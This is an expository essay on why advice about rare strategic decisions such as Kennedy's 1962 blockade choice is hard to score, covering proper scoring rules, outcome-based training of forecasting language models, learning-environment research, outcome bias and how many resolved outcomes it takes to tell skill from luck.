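# Judging strategic advice when outcomes are rare and slow

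## Strategic decisions, resolved outcomes and the question of transfer

Governments and armed forces occasionally face choices with large and lasting consequences, such as how to respond to a military crisis or whether to overturn a national policy. Officials, generals and scholars advise on these choices, and AI systems can now do so too. The usual way to judge an adviser is to compare their advice with what happened afterwards over many cases, but here the cases are few and the results come late. Short-range predictions are much easier to check, because hundreds of results can come in within months. It therefore matters whether skill at short-range prediction carries over to advice on rare and weighty decisions.

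A short-range prediction can be checked soon after it is made. On 18 January 2026 António José Seguro won the first round of Portugal's presidential election and the far-right candidate André Ventura came second, which sent both men into a runoff on 8 February, as Carvalho (2026) reported for Euronews. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models trained to forecast news events, includes "Will Ventura win the runoff?" among its example questions. Anyone who answered on the night of the first round had to wait three weeks for the result. Ventura lost, with 33.3% of the vote to Seguro's 66.7% (DW, 2026). A forecaster who had put Ventura's chance at 30% could then see how far off that was and go on to the next question.

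The participants in President Kennedy's decision of October 1962 had much less to learn from. American reconnaissance flights had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and on 20 October Kennedy's advisers brought him two plans, recorded in the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted a naval blockade to keep further missiles out, followed by negotiations to remove those already there. He conceded that this would be slow, would cause serious political trouble at home and might make the United States look weaker. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for an air strike before the Soviets could camouflage the missiles. McNamara expected a strike to kill several thousand Russians and lead to an invasion, and possibly then to general war. The next day Taylor told the president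 that a strike could destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. The officials present thought these were probably no more than 60% of the total, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). On those figures, a strike would at best have destroyed a little over half of the missiles on the island.

Kennedy chose the blockade, and the crisis ended without war. Some of the forecasts made that week resolved within days, including a 20 October intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through. The larger judgment, that a blockade was better than a strike, is harder to check because only the blockade was tried, and it produced no numerical measure of success. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, ranks Kennedy's conduct tenth among the best American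 foreign policy decisions, but that is an opinion and cannot serve as a score. Basic facts were also slow to emerge. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, admitted on 20 October that nobody knew whether nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. According to an account in *Time*, the Americans learned only thirty years later that 162 of them were already there, so an adviser who had assumed they were still on their way would have gone uncorrected until then.

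Kennedy's choice was a *strategic decision*, a rare choice with large and lasting consequences. Business research uses the term in a related sense. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) applies it to long-term courses of action that can determine a firm's performance, and lists "delayed and noisy feedback" among the difficulties. The Portuguese question was a *quick task*, a kind of task that recurs often and has a result within days or months. Ventura's defeat was its *resolved outcome*, a known result against which someone can score a prediction or advice. The *horizon* is the time between a forecast or decision and its outcome. It was 21 days for a forecast made on the night of the first round, and it ranged from 7 to 90 days across the questions that Turtel and colleagues used. *Transfer* occurs when skill gained or shown on one kind of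 task improves performance on another.

### How an outcome becomes a score

The most common score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wrote about the long-running dispute over how to grade weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the result *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

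(p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave Ventura a 30% chance scores 0.3² = 0.09, and one who gave him 90% scores 0.81. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A slightly better-informed beginner would use the *base rate*, which is how often an event happens across comparable cases. In the 965 questions that Turtel and colleagues kept for testing, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who answered 0.285 throughout would average about 0.204. On those questions, a forecaster must at least score below that to claim skill.

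Squaring the gap looks arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Suppose an event truly has a 70% chance. A forecaster who states *p* can expect, on average, a score of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest when *p* is exactly 0.7. Honesty is the best policy. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, and the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. A score that a forecaster optimises, on average, by stating the true probability is a *proper scoring rule*. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, give the strict form of the condition. If *q* is the true distribution of outcomes and higher scores are better, then reporting *q* must earn at least as much in expectation as reporting any other *p*, with equality only when *p* = *q*. The remaining 0.21 in the example is chance. The best possible forecaster cannot remove it, which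 is one reason why a single score says little about anyone.

The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also a proper rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. If an event rated at 1% occurs, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is about 4.6. In theory, forecasters expect to score best under either rule by reporting the probability they believe. But when Turtel and colleagues trained one language model under five proper rules, the resulting forecasters differed somewhat. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the version trained on the logarithmic score had the smallest calibration error.

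*Calibration* is the agreement, across many forecasts, between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that about 30% of the events a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates at 0.7 fail to happen. On 21 October 1962 the Air Force chief of staff put the chance of getting the known missile targets at "90 percent", according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. Checking his calibration would require a few dozen comparable estimates with known results. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because the beginner who answers 0.285 to everything is perfectly calibrated on those 965 questions but does not separate likely events from unlikely ones.

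### Outcomes for training and outcomes for checking

*Outcome-based training* adjusts a model by rewarding it according to how events turned out. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The trainers pick an event whose result is already known and choose an earlier cutoff date. The model sees only news published up to that date and reasons its way to a probability several times for the same question. A separate language model, which reads the later news and never sees the forecasts, establishes whether the event happened. Each forecast's score against that result is its reward. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question and makes the better-than-average reasoning more likely in future.

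Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Ventura question and the reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better. Ventura lost, so *y* is 0 and the average reward is −0.075.

| Stated probability of a Ventura win | Reward | Reward minus group average | That line of reasoning becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.16 | −0.085 | less likely |
| 0.30 | −0.09 | −0.015 | slightly less likely |
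| 0.20 | −0.04 | +0.035 | more likely |
| 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.065 | more likely still |

The adjustment favours 0.10 even if 0.30 was the sounder reading of the evidence in January, so the lesson from a single question can be wrong. Over thousands of questions such errors tend to cancel, and the proper scoring rule pulls the model towards honest probabilities. The method therefore needs many outcomes. *Future-as-Label* used 5,120 training questions, and the comparison of scoring rules used 7,076. Ye and colleagues had the model forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. But forecasts of one election on four dates share one result, so the number of independent outcomes is still 1,028.

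The method also limits how long-range the forecasts can be. A language model may have read about any event that predates the end of its training text, and could then recall the result instead of forecasting it. Both teams therefore used only events that resolved after that point. For Ye and colleagues, this left a window of seven months, from August 2025 to February 2026, which is too short to test a decision whose results take ten years to appear.

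Outcomes can be used for *validation* as well as training. Validation means checking that a system performs as claimed on cases not used in training. For this purpose, *Future-as-Label* held back 500 of its own questions and added 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, all with forecast dates later than any in the training set.

A shortage of strategic outcomes affects training and validation differently. Developers can train a model on substitutes, such as short-range questions or simulated crises, and it might learn something useful about blockades without ever being scored on one. Validation has no such substitute. Good scores on elections three weeks away confirm skill at that task, but treating them as evidence about blockades requires already knowing that the skill transfers, which is still in doubt. A developer could therefore build an excellent strategic adviser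 and have no way to tell it from a poor one. Famous historical cases, such as the Cuban missile crisis, are of limited help because a language model's training data includes their outcomes.

### When experience produces skill

Psychologists faced much the same problem with human experts. Daniel Kahneman had run experiments that exposed faulty intuitions, while Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions worked, such as firefighting commanders. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that experience produces skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably predict what follows, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care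 had both. Some could identify infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how.

Strategic decisions plainly fail the second condition, but it is less clear whether they fail the first. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term forecasts of political events as close to hopeless. They class warfare with poker, however, as highly uncertain but regular enough that the best moves reliably improve the odds. Kennedy's problem had elements of both. If strategic decisions have such regularities and lack only feedback, a learner might pick up the regularities elsewhere and transfer them, which would be impossible if there were none. Kahneman and Klein support the pessimistic view with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts made long-term political forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They conclude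 that the task itself is impossible. That seems too quick, because by their own account such experts also lack good feedback and might have failed for that reason alone.

The same article's idea of "fractionated" expertise bears even more directly on transfer. Kahneman and Klein use the term for professionals who have real skill at some tasks but little at closely related ones. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. An intelligence analyst may know a conflict closely and get plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term judgments, while feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman and Klein think fractionated expertise is the rule, and warn that success at the tasks professionals do well leads to unfounded confidence at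 the tasks they do badly.

A statistical system might do better than the human intuition discussed so far. Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms can outperform people where regularities are weak, because algorithms apply weak cues consistently. Their conditions for this include a measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. Strategic decisions mostly do not meet these conditions, though quick tasks can.

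In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished *kind* learning environments, where feedback is plentiful, accurate and tied to the right action, from *wicked* ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked environment was that of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between them, so he infected the people whose illness he then correctly predicted.

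*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later restated the distinction as a comparison between the setting where someone learns and the setting where they apply what they learned. An environment is kind when the two match, apart from random noise, and wicked when they differ systematically. For example, a manager who has only seen how high-scoring applicants perform has no basis for judging low-scoring ones. The paper relates this to Edward Thorndike's 1903 theory of transfer, in which learning carries over to the extent that the two settings share identical elements.

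A model that learns from quick tasks and is then used for strategic decisions faces at least two mismatches. First, it has to judge outcomes over longer horizons than any it has seen. Second, a president's adviser, like the physician, helps bring about the result, whereas the forecaster of a Portuguese runoff does not affect it. Hogarth and colleagues add that larger samples might not help when the mismatch is systematic. Ten thousand more election questions could make a model better at forecasting elections without making it better at judging crises. But Hogarth and colleagues also treat mismatch as a matter of degree, and settings that partly overlap can still support some correct inferences. How much quick tasks and strategic decisions overlap is an empirical question.

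Whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to strategic decisions has also become a practical question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems probably now match superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, on that benchmark. Because strategic decisions are so rarely scored, it is unclear what evidence could show that this skill carries over to them.

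## Why a strategic decision rarely yields a usable score

Scoring a forecast of the Portuguese runoff took only a stated probability and an election result. To score Kennedy's choice of a blockade in the Cuban missile crisis, an evaluator would need comparable decisions, prompt and honest evidence, some knowledge of how an air strike would have gone, and agreement about what the president was trying to achieve. The crisis is a favourable case, because Kennedy secretly taped his advisers' meetings and historians have studied the episode intensively, but it still yields no usable score.

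### Few cases

The number of comparable cases depends on how loosely one defines "comparable". Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, counts twelve well-documented contexts in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons, from the Berlin crisis of 1948 to the Middle East crisis of 1973. A case qualifies if a top official argued for nuclear use in a high-level meeting, ordered a study of it during a crisis or put nuclear forces on heightened alert. The twelve therefore include General Westmoreland's secret study of nuclear options during the siege of Khe Sanh in 1968, which has little in common with Kennedy's problem in the Cuban missile crisis. Bennett's closest category to that crisis covers those in which two nuclear powers might be tempted to strike first, and he names only four: Berlin in 1961, Cuba, and the confrontations between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2002. McGeorge Bundy,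 Kennedy's national security adviser, stressed that nothing like the missile crisis had occurred in the quarter-century after it, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Danger and Survival*.

Organisations often have to learn from very few cases. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe two ways of doing so. An organisation can draw more observations and interpretations from a single event, or it can simulate experience by working through what nearly happened or might have happened. Neither method guarantees valid knowledge. March and colleagues also point out that the members of an organisation may agree on what an event meant and still be wrong about it.

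Engineers who study near misses simulate experience in this sense. The Concorde airliner had no fatal accident until July 2000, when one crashed after runway debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. But Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that Concorde tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate on slower airliners, and that more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst studying these partial failures might well have grounded the fleet in time. Hellman applies the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, treating each year since 1955 as a coin toss that could have come up nuclear war. All 66 tosses came up peaceful, but a simple tally of results leaves out that the coin teetered on its edge in 1962.

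It is hard to decide how much a near miss should count. During the blockade, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its commander, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Hellman thinks around 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a launch, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon. Bennett counts three senior officers, of whom only Arkhipov was opposed at first, but declines to calculate odds from that count because Arkhipov may usually have won such arguments. Engineers could have checked their guesses about the Concorde against fires and crashes on other aircraft, but nobody has data on what follows the launch of a nuclear torpedo.

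### Late evidence

The blockade produced its main result within days, but important facts about the crisis emerged only decades later. The Americans who wanted to invade Cuba gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons. The troops did have them, but this came out only in 1992. The first report of Savitsky's order came in 2002. A reviewer who graded the invasion advice in 1963, 1993 and 2003 could reasonably have given it three different grades, and by 2003 most of the officials who might have learned from it had retired or died.

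Other strategic decisions take a long time to judge because the effects themselves are slow to appear. Pozniak and Sania (2026) note in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that the consequences of a diplomatic decision may unfold over months or years, involve actors nobody had considered, and be hard to attribute to any one choice. A reviewer of a ten-year-old sanctions policy has to separate its effects from those of everything else that happened in the decade.

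### The option that nobody tried

Early in the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers, and Kennedy himself, favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. An undelivered version of his televised speech announced that the air force had already carried out the strikes. Judging the blockade to be the better choice requires a claim about what would have happened if he had ordered those strikes instead.

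Robert McNamara later said that if the president had gone ahead, the invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire", and the United States would have had to respond in kind. His testimony is informed, but it is still conjecture, and it concerns a strike followed by an invasion. It is much weaker evidence about a strike with no landing, after which Khrushchev might have retaliated in Berlin, backed down, or done something nobody has thought of. Physicians also cannot know how a patient would have fared on the other treatment, but they can look at similar patients who received it.

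*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* uses a formal model to show that more experience would not necessarily solve this problem. In the model, rival firms delegate their strategy to AI agents. Each agent has a set of possible business models, which may number in the trillions, and a set of theories about what each choice will lead to. It starts by giving every theory some weight. In each period, it forecasts a limited distance ahead and picks the business model that looks best. It then observes what happens, but not what the rejected business models would have earned, and shifts weight towards the theories that predicted well.

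The agents end up in what game theorists call a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Their predictions about the path they are on become almost perfect, and they make the best choices available given their beliefs. Their beliefs about other paths can still be wrong, because nothing they observe contradicts them. They experiment only while it looks worthwhile to them, and they can stop before trying better options.

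Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser repeatedly faces a choice between a blockade and a strike, and believes that blockades succeed 60% of the time and strikes 50%. The adviser is right about blockades, but strikes actually succeed 80% of the time. The adviser recommends a blockade every time, forecasts a 60% chance of success and is perfectly calibrated. The average Brier score is 0.24, the best anyone could achieve when forecasting those blockades. After a thousand crises, the adviser would have an excellent forecasting record and would still be recommending the worse option.

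The model's assumptions mostly favour the agents. They have a single, measurable goal (the discounted value of the firm's cash flow), as many periods as they need, and at least one theory in the library that matches the process generating what they observe. Governments have none of these advantages, so a foreign ministry would probably not even become well calibrated. In principle, deliberately trying the option that looks worse would supply the missing evidence. A firm can sometimes do that in one of its markets, but no government will bomb another country's missile sites to improve its estimates. In the model, a human manager can restart the learning by adding a new option to the catalogue, but has little reason to do so when profits are already high. The paper assumes that only humans can sense that something is missing from the catalogue, and leaves open how long that will stay true.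 The trap does not depend on this assumption, and earlier management research found human organisations caught in it too.

### Good choices and good luck

War did not follow the blockade, but how much that counts in the blockade's favour depends partly on how likely war was, and the people closest to the crisis disagreed about that. Kennedy later put the odds between one in three and even. Bundy thought the risk of nuclear war had been fairly small, because both leaders were painfully aware of what it would mean. *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a later conference in Moscow had not fundamentally changed his mind. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, said one in ten. *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* reproduces a passage in which Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who worked on the crisis for the Pentagon, put the risk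 on the most dangerous day higher than Nitze's figure. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* judged that the two sides had come "dangerously close to war".

These estimates do not all concern the same event. Bennett reports Kennedy's odds as odds of nuclear war and Hellman reports them as odds of war, while Ellsberg was writing about a particular day. Even if everyone had meant the same thing, the peaceful ending would do little to settle the matter. Suppose that one analyst thought the blockade carried a 2% risk of war and another thought 50%, and that a reader began by giving the two equal credit. Peace had a 98% chance on the lower estimate and a 50% chance on the higher one. Having seen peace, the reader should therefore give the lower estimate a weight of

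0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50) ≈ 0.66

This is a small shift, given that the two views are very far apart. If the higher estimate is Nitze's 10%, the same calculation gives 0.52, which is almost where the reader started. Nitze's Brier score is 0.01, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecaster who said even odds. If Savitsky's torpedo had started a nuclear war, the scores would have been 0.81 and 0.25, and the ranking would have reversed. The ranking therefore depended on how persuasive one officer was.

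The calculation also leaves out the air strike. If a strike carried a 1% risk of war, a blockade with a 10% risk was the more dangerous choice. If a strike carried a 60% risk, the blockade was far safer. The chance of peace after a blockade is 90% in both cases, so the absence of war is weak evidence about how dangerous the blockade was and no direct evidence about whether it was safer than a strike. Enough repeated decisions of the same kind would at least improve the estimate of the blockade's risk.

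### Why people score by results anyway

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, even when they have all the relevant probabilities. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students fifteen short medical cases. In one, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of the people who had it. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They saw the case twice, well apart in the sequence, once with the operation succeeding and once with the patient dying. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the decision and the information available to the physician were the same.

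Across all matched pairs of cases, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the effect. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Another of the experiments is closer to the choice between a blockade and a strike, because participants also learned how the rejected option would have turned out. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if it would have won. The disclosures of 1992 may have had a similar effect on opinions of Kennedy. They made the rejected invasion look disastrous and the blockade therefore look wiser, although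 none of his advisers had that information.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original study. The effect also appeared among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count. Baron and Hershey's students mostly regarded judging by outcomes as an error, but most participants in the replication thought outcomes should count, so for them it was closer to a principle. The replication covered one medical scenario, and neither team tested judgments about foreign policy.

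Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. If a space shuttle blows up and nothing else is known, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. Outcomes can also improve the probabilities people use next time, provided there is a series of similar decisions. Evaluators of strategic decisions often lack the decision-maker's information, so they have a legitimate reason to look at results. But they seldom have a series of similar decisions, and one result is a poor guide to what the decision-maker knew.

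### Disputed success, hidden evidence and changing conditions

There is also no agreed outcome to score. The Soviet Union publicly removed its missiles from Cuba. In return, the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly removed its own missiles from Turkey and Italy. An official who cared only about the missiles in Cuba would count this as a complete success, but one who wanted Castro gone or worried about how allies would see the trade would not. The historian Arthur Schlesinger thought the thirteen days had shown the world American determination and responsibility in the use of power. Richard Walton, in the chapter *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, rejected the view that this was Kennedy's greatest triumph and argued that going to the brink of nuclear war was irresponsible and unnecessary. Both knew there had been no war, but they disagreed about whether Kennedy should have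 risked one.

Pozniak and Sania regard this kind of dispute as a permanent feature of foreign policy. Governments pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and their own political survival at the same time, and deciding how to weigh these goals is itself political. An evaluator could make the scoring consistent by fixing the weights in advance, but people who reject the weights would have no reason to accept the scores.

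Secrecy also distorts the available evidence. Anyone who judged the Cuban missile crisis settlement by the terms published in 1962 saw a better deal for the United States than the one Kennedy had made. Bennett observes that governments have very strong incentives to hide nuclear close calls, and that most of the known ones involve the United States largely because it has declassified the most documents. Much of what is known about Soviet incidents comes from American intelligence work and from memoirs published after the Soviet Union collapsed. Least is known about the other nuclear states, including China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. A learner trained on the public record would therefore see mainly American crises, and could wrongly infer that the United States is more reckless than other nuclear states.

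Circumstances have usually changed by the time another case comes along, partly because governments reacted to the last one. After the 1962 missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link so that they would not have to improvise again. Other changes have probably made crises harder to manage. Kennedy kept the missiles secret for about a week by pressuring newspapers, and during that week several advisers switched from favoring air strikes to favoring the blockade. Hellman doubts that a president would have as much time with today's more scattered media. Bennett expects future nuclear risks to come mostly from newer powers with small, dispersed arsenals, politically powerful officers and limited warning systems, and thinks these risks will look less like the Soviet–American stand-off that produced most of the known close calls. Hellman's own estimates assume a constant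 yearly risk. He accepts that the risk was not constant in the past, since the worst month of the missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the whole period's danger, but he argues that nobody can say when the next such month will come.

### How little research there is on AI advice, and which parts can be scored

Pozniak and Sania of Harvard's Belfer Center wrote their paper about AI systems in particular. They argue that foreign policy is hard even to set up as a test. The board game *Diplomacy*, a common stand-in, has fixed moves and rules, whereas real negotiators can propose almost anything and can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules.

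They also tried to measure how much evaluation research exists. They screened 79,954 records of work published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, then used language models to help examine the 1,370 most promising more closely. They found twelve relevant papers. Seven used proxies such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*-style games. The other five dealt with real-world statecraft, including how language models escalate conflicts, how they differ from human experts in wargames, and how they are biased in territorial disputes. Judging by those subjects, the research is mainly about how models behave, and much less about whether their advice would have turned out well.

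The count of twelve papers is more informative than their 0.015% share of the total, because most of the records had nothing to do with foreign policy. The count may be somewhat low, since a relevant study can have an unhelpful abstract, although a check of 500 records that the screen would have excluded found no relevant studies. Governments and their suppliers may also hold classified evaluations that no public search could find. A further 413 papers covered neighbouring subjects, especially cyber operations and general negotiation.

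Advisers can still be tested. Pozniak and Sania propose dividing the work into limited tasks and testing each one, rather than ranking models by their overall skill at foreign policy. The tasks are mapping the actors and their constraints, detecting signs of escalation, generating options, reviewing draft texts and monitoring whether the parties keep an agreement. Evaluators can easily count errors such as false alarms when a system flags escalation, and they can check whether a list of options leaves out an obvious legal problem. Pozniak and Sania also want to compare people alone, models alone and the two together, because a model that looks impressive by itself may add nothing to what a ministry already does.

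Kennedy's decision divides up in much the same way, and some of its parts did eventually receive answers.

| Question in October 1962 | What would answer it | When the answer came |
|---|---|---|
| Will the Soviets use force to push ships through a blockade? | The conduct of the ships | Within days |
| Have nuclear warheads reached Cuba? | Soviet disclosures | About 30 years later |
| Could forcing submarines to surface provoke a nuclear attack? | Accounts from the Soviet side | 40 years later, in part |
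| What share of the known missiles would a strike destroy? | An air strike | Never |
| Is a blockade better than a strike? | Both courses of action and an agreed measure of success | Never |

An adviser who often gave correct answers to questions that are settled quickly would deserve more trust than one with no record. But those questions aren't a random sample of the questions a strategic decision depends on. They tend to be about what the other side will do next, whereas the choice between a blockade and a strike in the Cuban missile crisis depended mostly on what would have followed a strike, which never happened. Somebody also has to combine the answers and decide how much risk of war was worth running to get the missiles out. Pozniak and Sania leave that to an accountable human official. An evaluator could still score how well the official reasoned, but couldn't get a usable score from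 the outcome.

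## How many outcomes it takes to tell good judgment from luck

Even if every strategic decision came with a stated probability and a prompt, undisputed result, an evaluator would still need enough results to tell a good adviser from a lucky one. The number needed depends on how much the advisers differ and how rare the event is, and the evaluator can calculate it in advance with a little algebra.

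### Two advisers and a run of events

Two advisers forecast a run of independent events, each with a true probability *q*. The better adviser always states *q*, and the worse one always states *q* + *d*. If *y* is again the result, 1 or 0, the worse adviser's Brier score exceeds the better one's by

(q + d − y)² − (q − y)² = d² + 2d(q − y)

On average *y* equals *q*, so the last term averages zero and the expected gap is *d*². For an adviser who is always off by ten percentage points, the expected gap is therefore only 0.01 per forecast. Luck makes the actual gap vary through the last term. The variance of *y* is *q*(1 − *q*), and multiplying *y* by 2*d* multiplies its variance by 4*d*², so the variance of the gap is 4*d*²*q*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.092, about nine times the expected gap.

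Averaging over *n* events leaves the expected gap unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √n. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's *power*). On a bell curve, the expected gap must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations from zero. Setting d² equal to 2.80 × 2d√(q(1 − q)/n) and solving for *n* gives

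n ≈ 31.4 × q(1 − q) / d²

For events with a 30% chance, detecting a ten-point error takes about 659 cases, and detecting a twenty-point error takes 165. Halving the error quadruples the number of cases needed, so a five-point error takes more than 2,600.

The formula understates the number of cases needed, because it assumes that one adviser is exactly right. If one adviser overstates every probability by 10 percentage points and the other understates it by 15, the same method gives about 2,640 cases. A small sample can favor the worse adviser. Suppose there are twelve possible events, each with a true chance of 30%, and one adviser correctly says 30% while the other says 40%. The worse adviser gets the better score if five or more of the events happen, which has a 28% probability.

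In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derived the same variance for AI agents that compete against prediction market prices. They assumed even-odds events and agents whose forecasts differ from the market price by 15 points, and they tested only whether the agent was better than the market, which takes fewer cases. Detecting an average advantage of 0.02 in Brier score required about 350 outcomes, and detecting one of 0.01 required 1,392.

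MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that over 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%. MacKay's department at York runs football forecasting tournaments. He won the first by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

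Good forecasters often have similar scores. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters led the best AI systems on its benchmark by 0.017, a lead that has probably disappeared since. With gaps of that size, a contest between professional forecasters and AI systems can easily end in a statistical tie. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 tournament questions to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating with one another. Depending on the set-up, an effect had to be at least 0.023 to 0.061 on the logarithmic score for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effects observed in the four set-ups were all 0.022 or smaller, and only one was statistically significant.

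### Events that have not happened

Many strategic judgments concern much rarer events. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. An evaluator can compare them with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability one adviser gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. A year with a nuclear war favours the 1% adviser by 0.01/0.001, or 10 to 1. A year without one favours the 0.1% adviser by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. The ratios for independent years multiply, so their logarithms add.

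If 1% is the true figure, the average yearly gain in its favour is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.01407

This is also the average yearly difference between the two advisers' logarithmic scores. The natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so the evidence takes on average about 213 years (2.996/0.01407) to reach 20 to 1. At 1% a year, about two nuclear wars would occur in that time, and they would supply all of the evidence for the higher figure, since every year without one counts against it. If 0.1% is the true figure, it would take 331 consecutive years without a nuclear war to reach 20 to 1.

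Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since August 1945. If one adviser puts the yearly chance of such use at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, 81 years without it are about 2.1 times as likely under the lower estimate, since (0.999/0.99)⁸¹ ≈ 2.1. A reader who began undecided between the advisers would now put about two-thirds of their confidence in the lower estimate.

Real forecasters disagree by as much as these two. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists forecasts made in the autumn of 2022, during the war in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 1.6% chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine within twelve months, while the physicist Max Tegmark gave 17% for an imminent global nuclear war. These events differ slightly, but even if both forecasts had been about the same event in the same year, a year without it would have favoured the lower forecast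 by only 0.984/0.83, or about 1.2 to 1.

An evaluator can also ask how high the risk could be, given that nothing has happened. The usual upper limit is the yearly risk *p* at which 81 quiet years would still have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05

The solution is 3.6%. Medical statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the number of trials and here gives 3.7%. At a yearly risk of 3.6%, the chance of a nuclear war within ten years would be about 31%. The record since 1945 is therefore compatible with a risk near zero and with a risk of almost one in three per decade. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug trials, warns against calling a treatment safe because no harm occurred, and tells reviewers to check how many patients the trial followed and for how long. The calculation for nuclear war assumes a constant yearly risk, as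 Hellman's estimates do.

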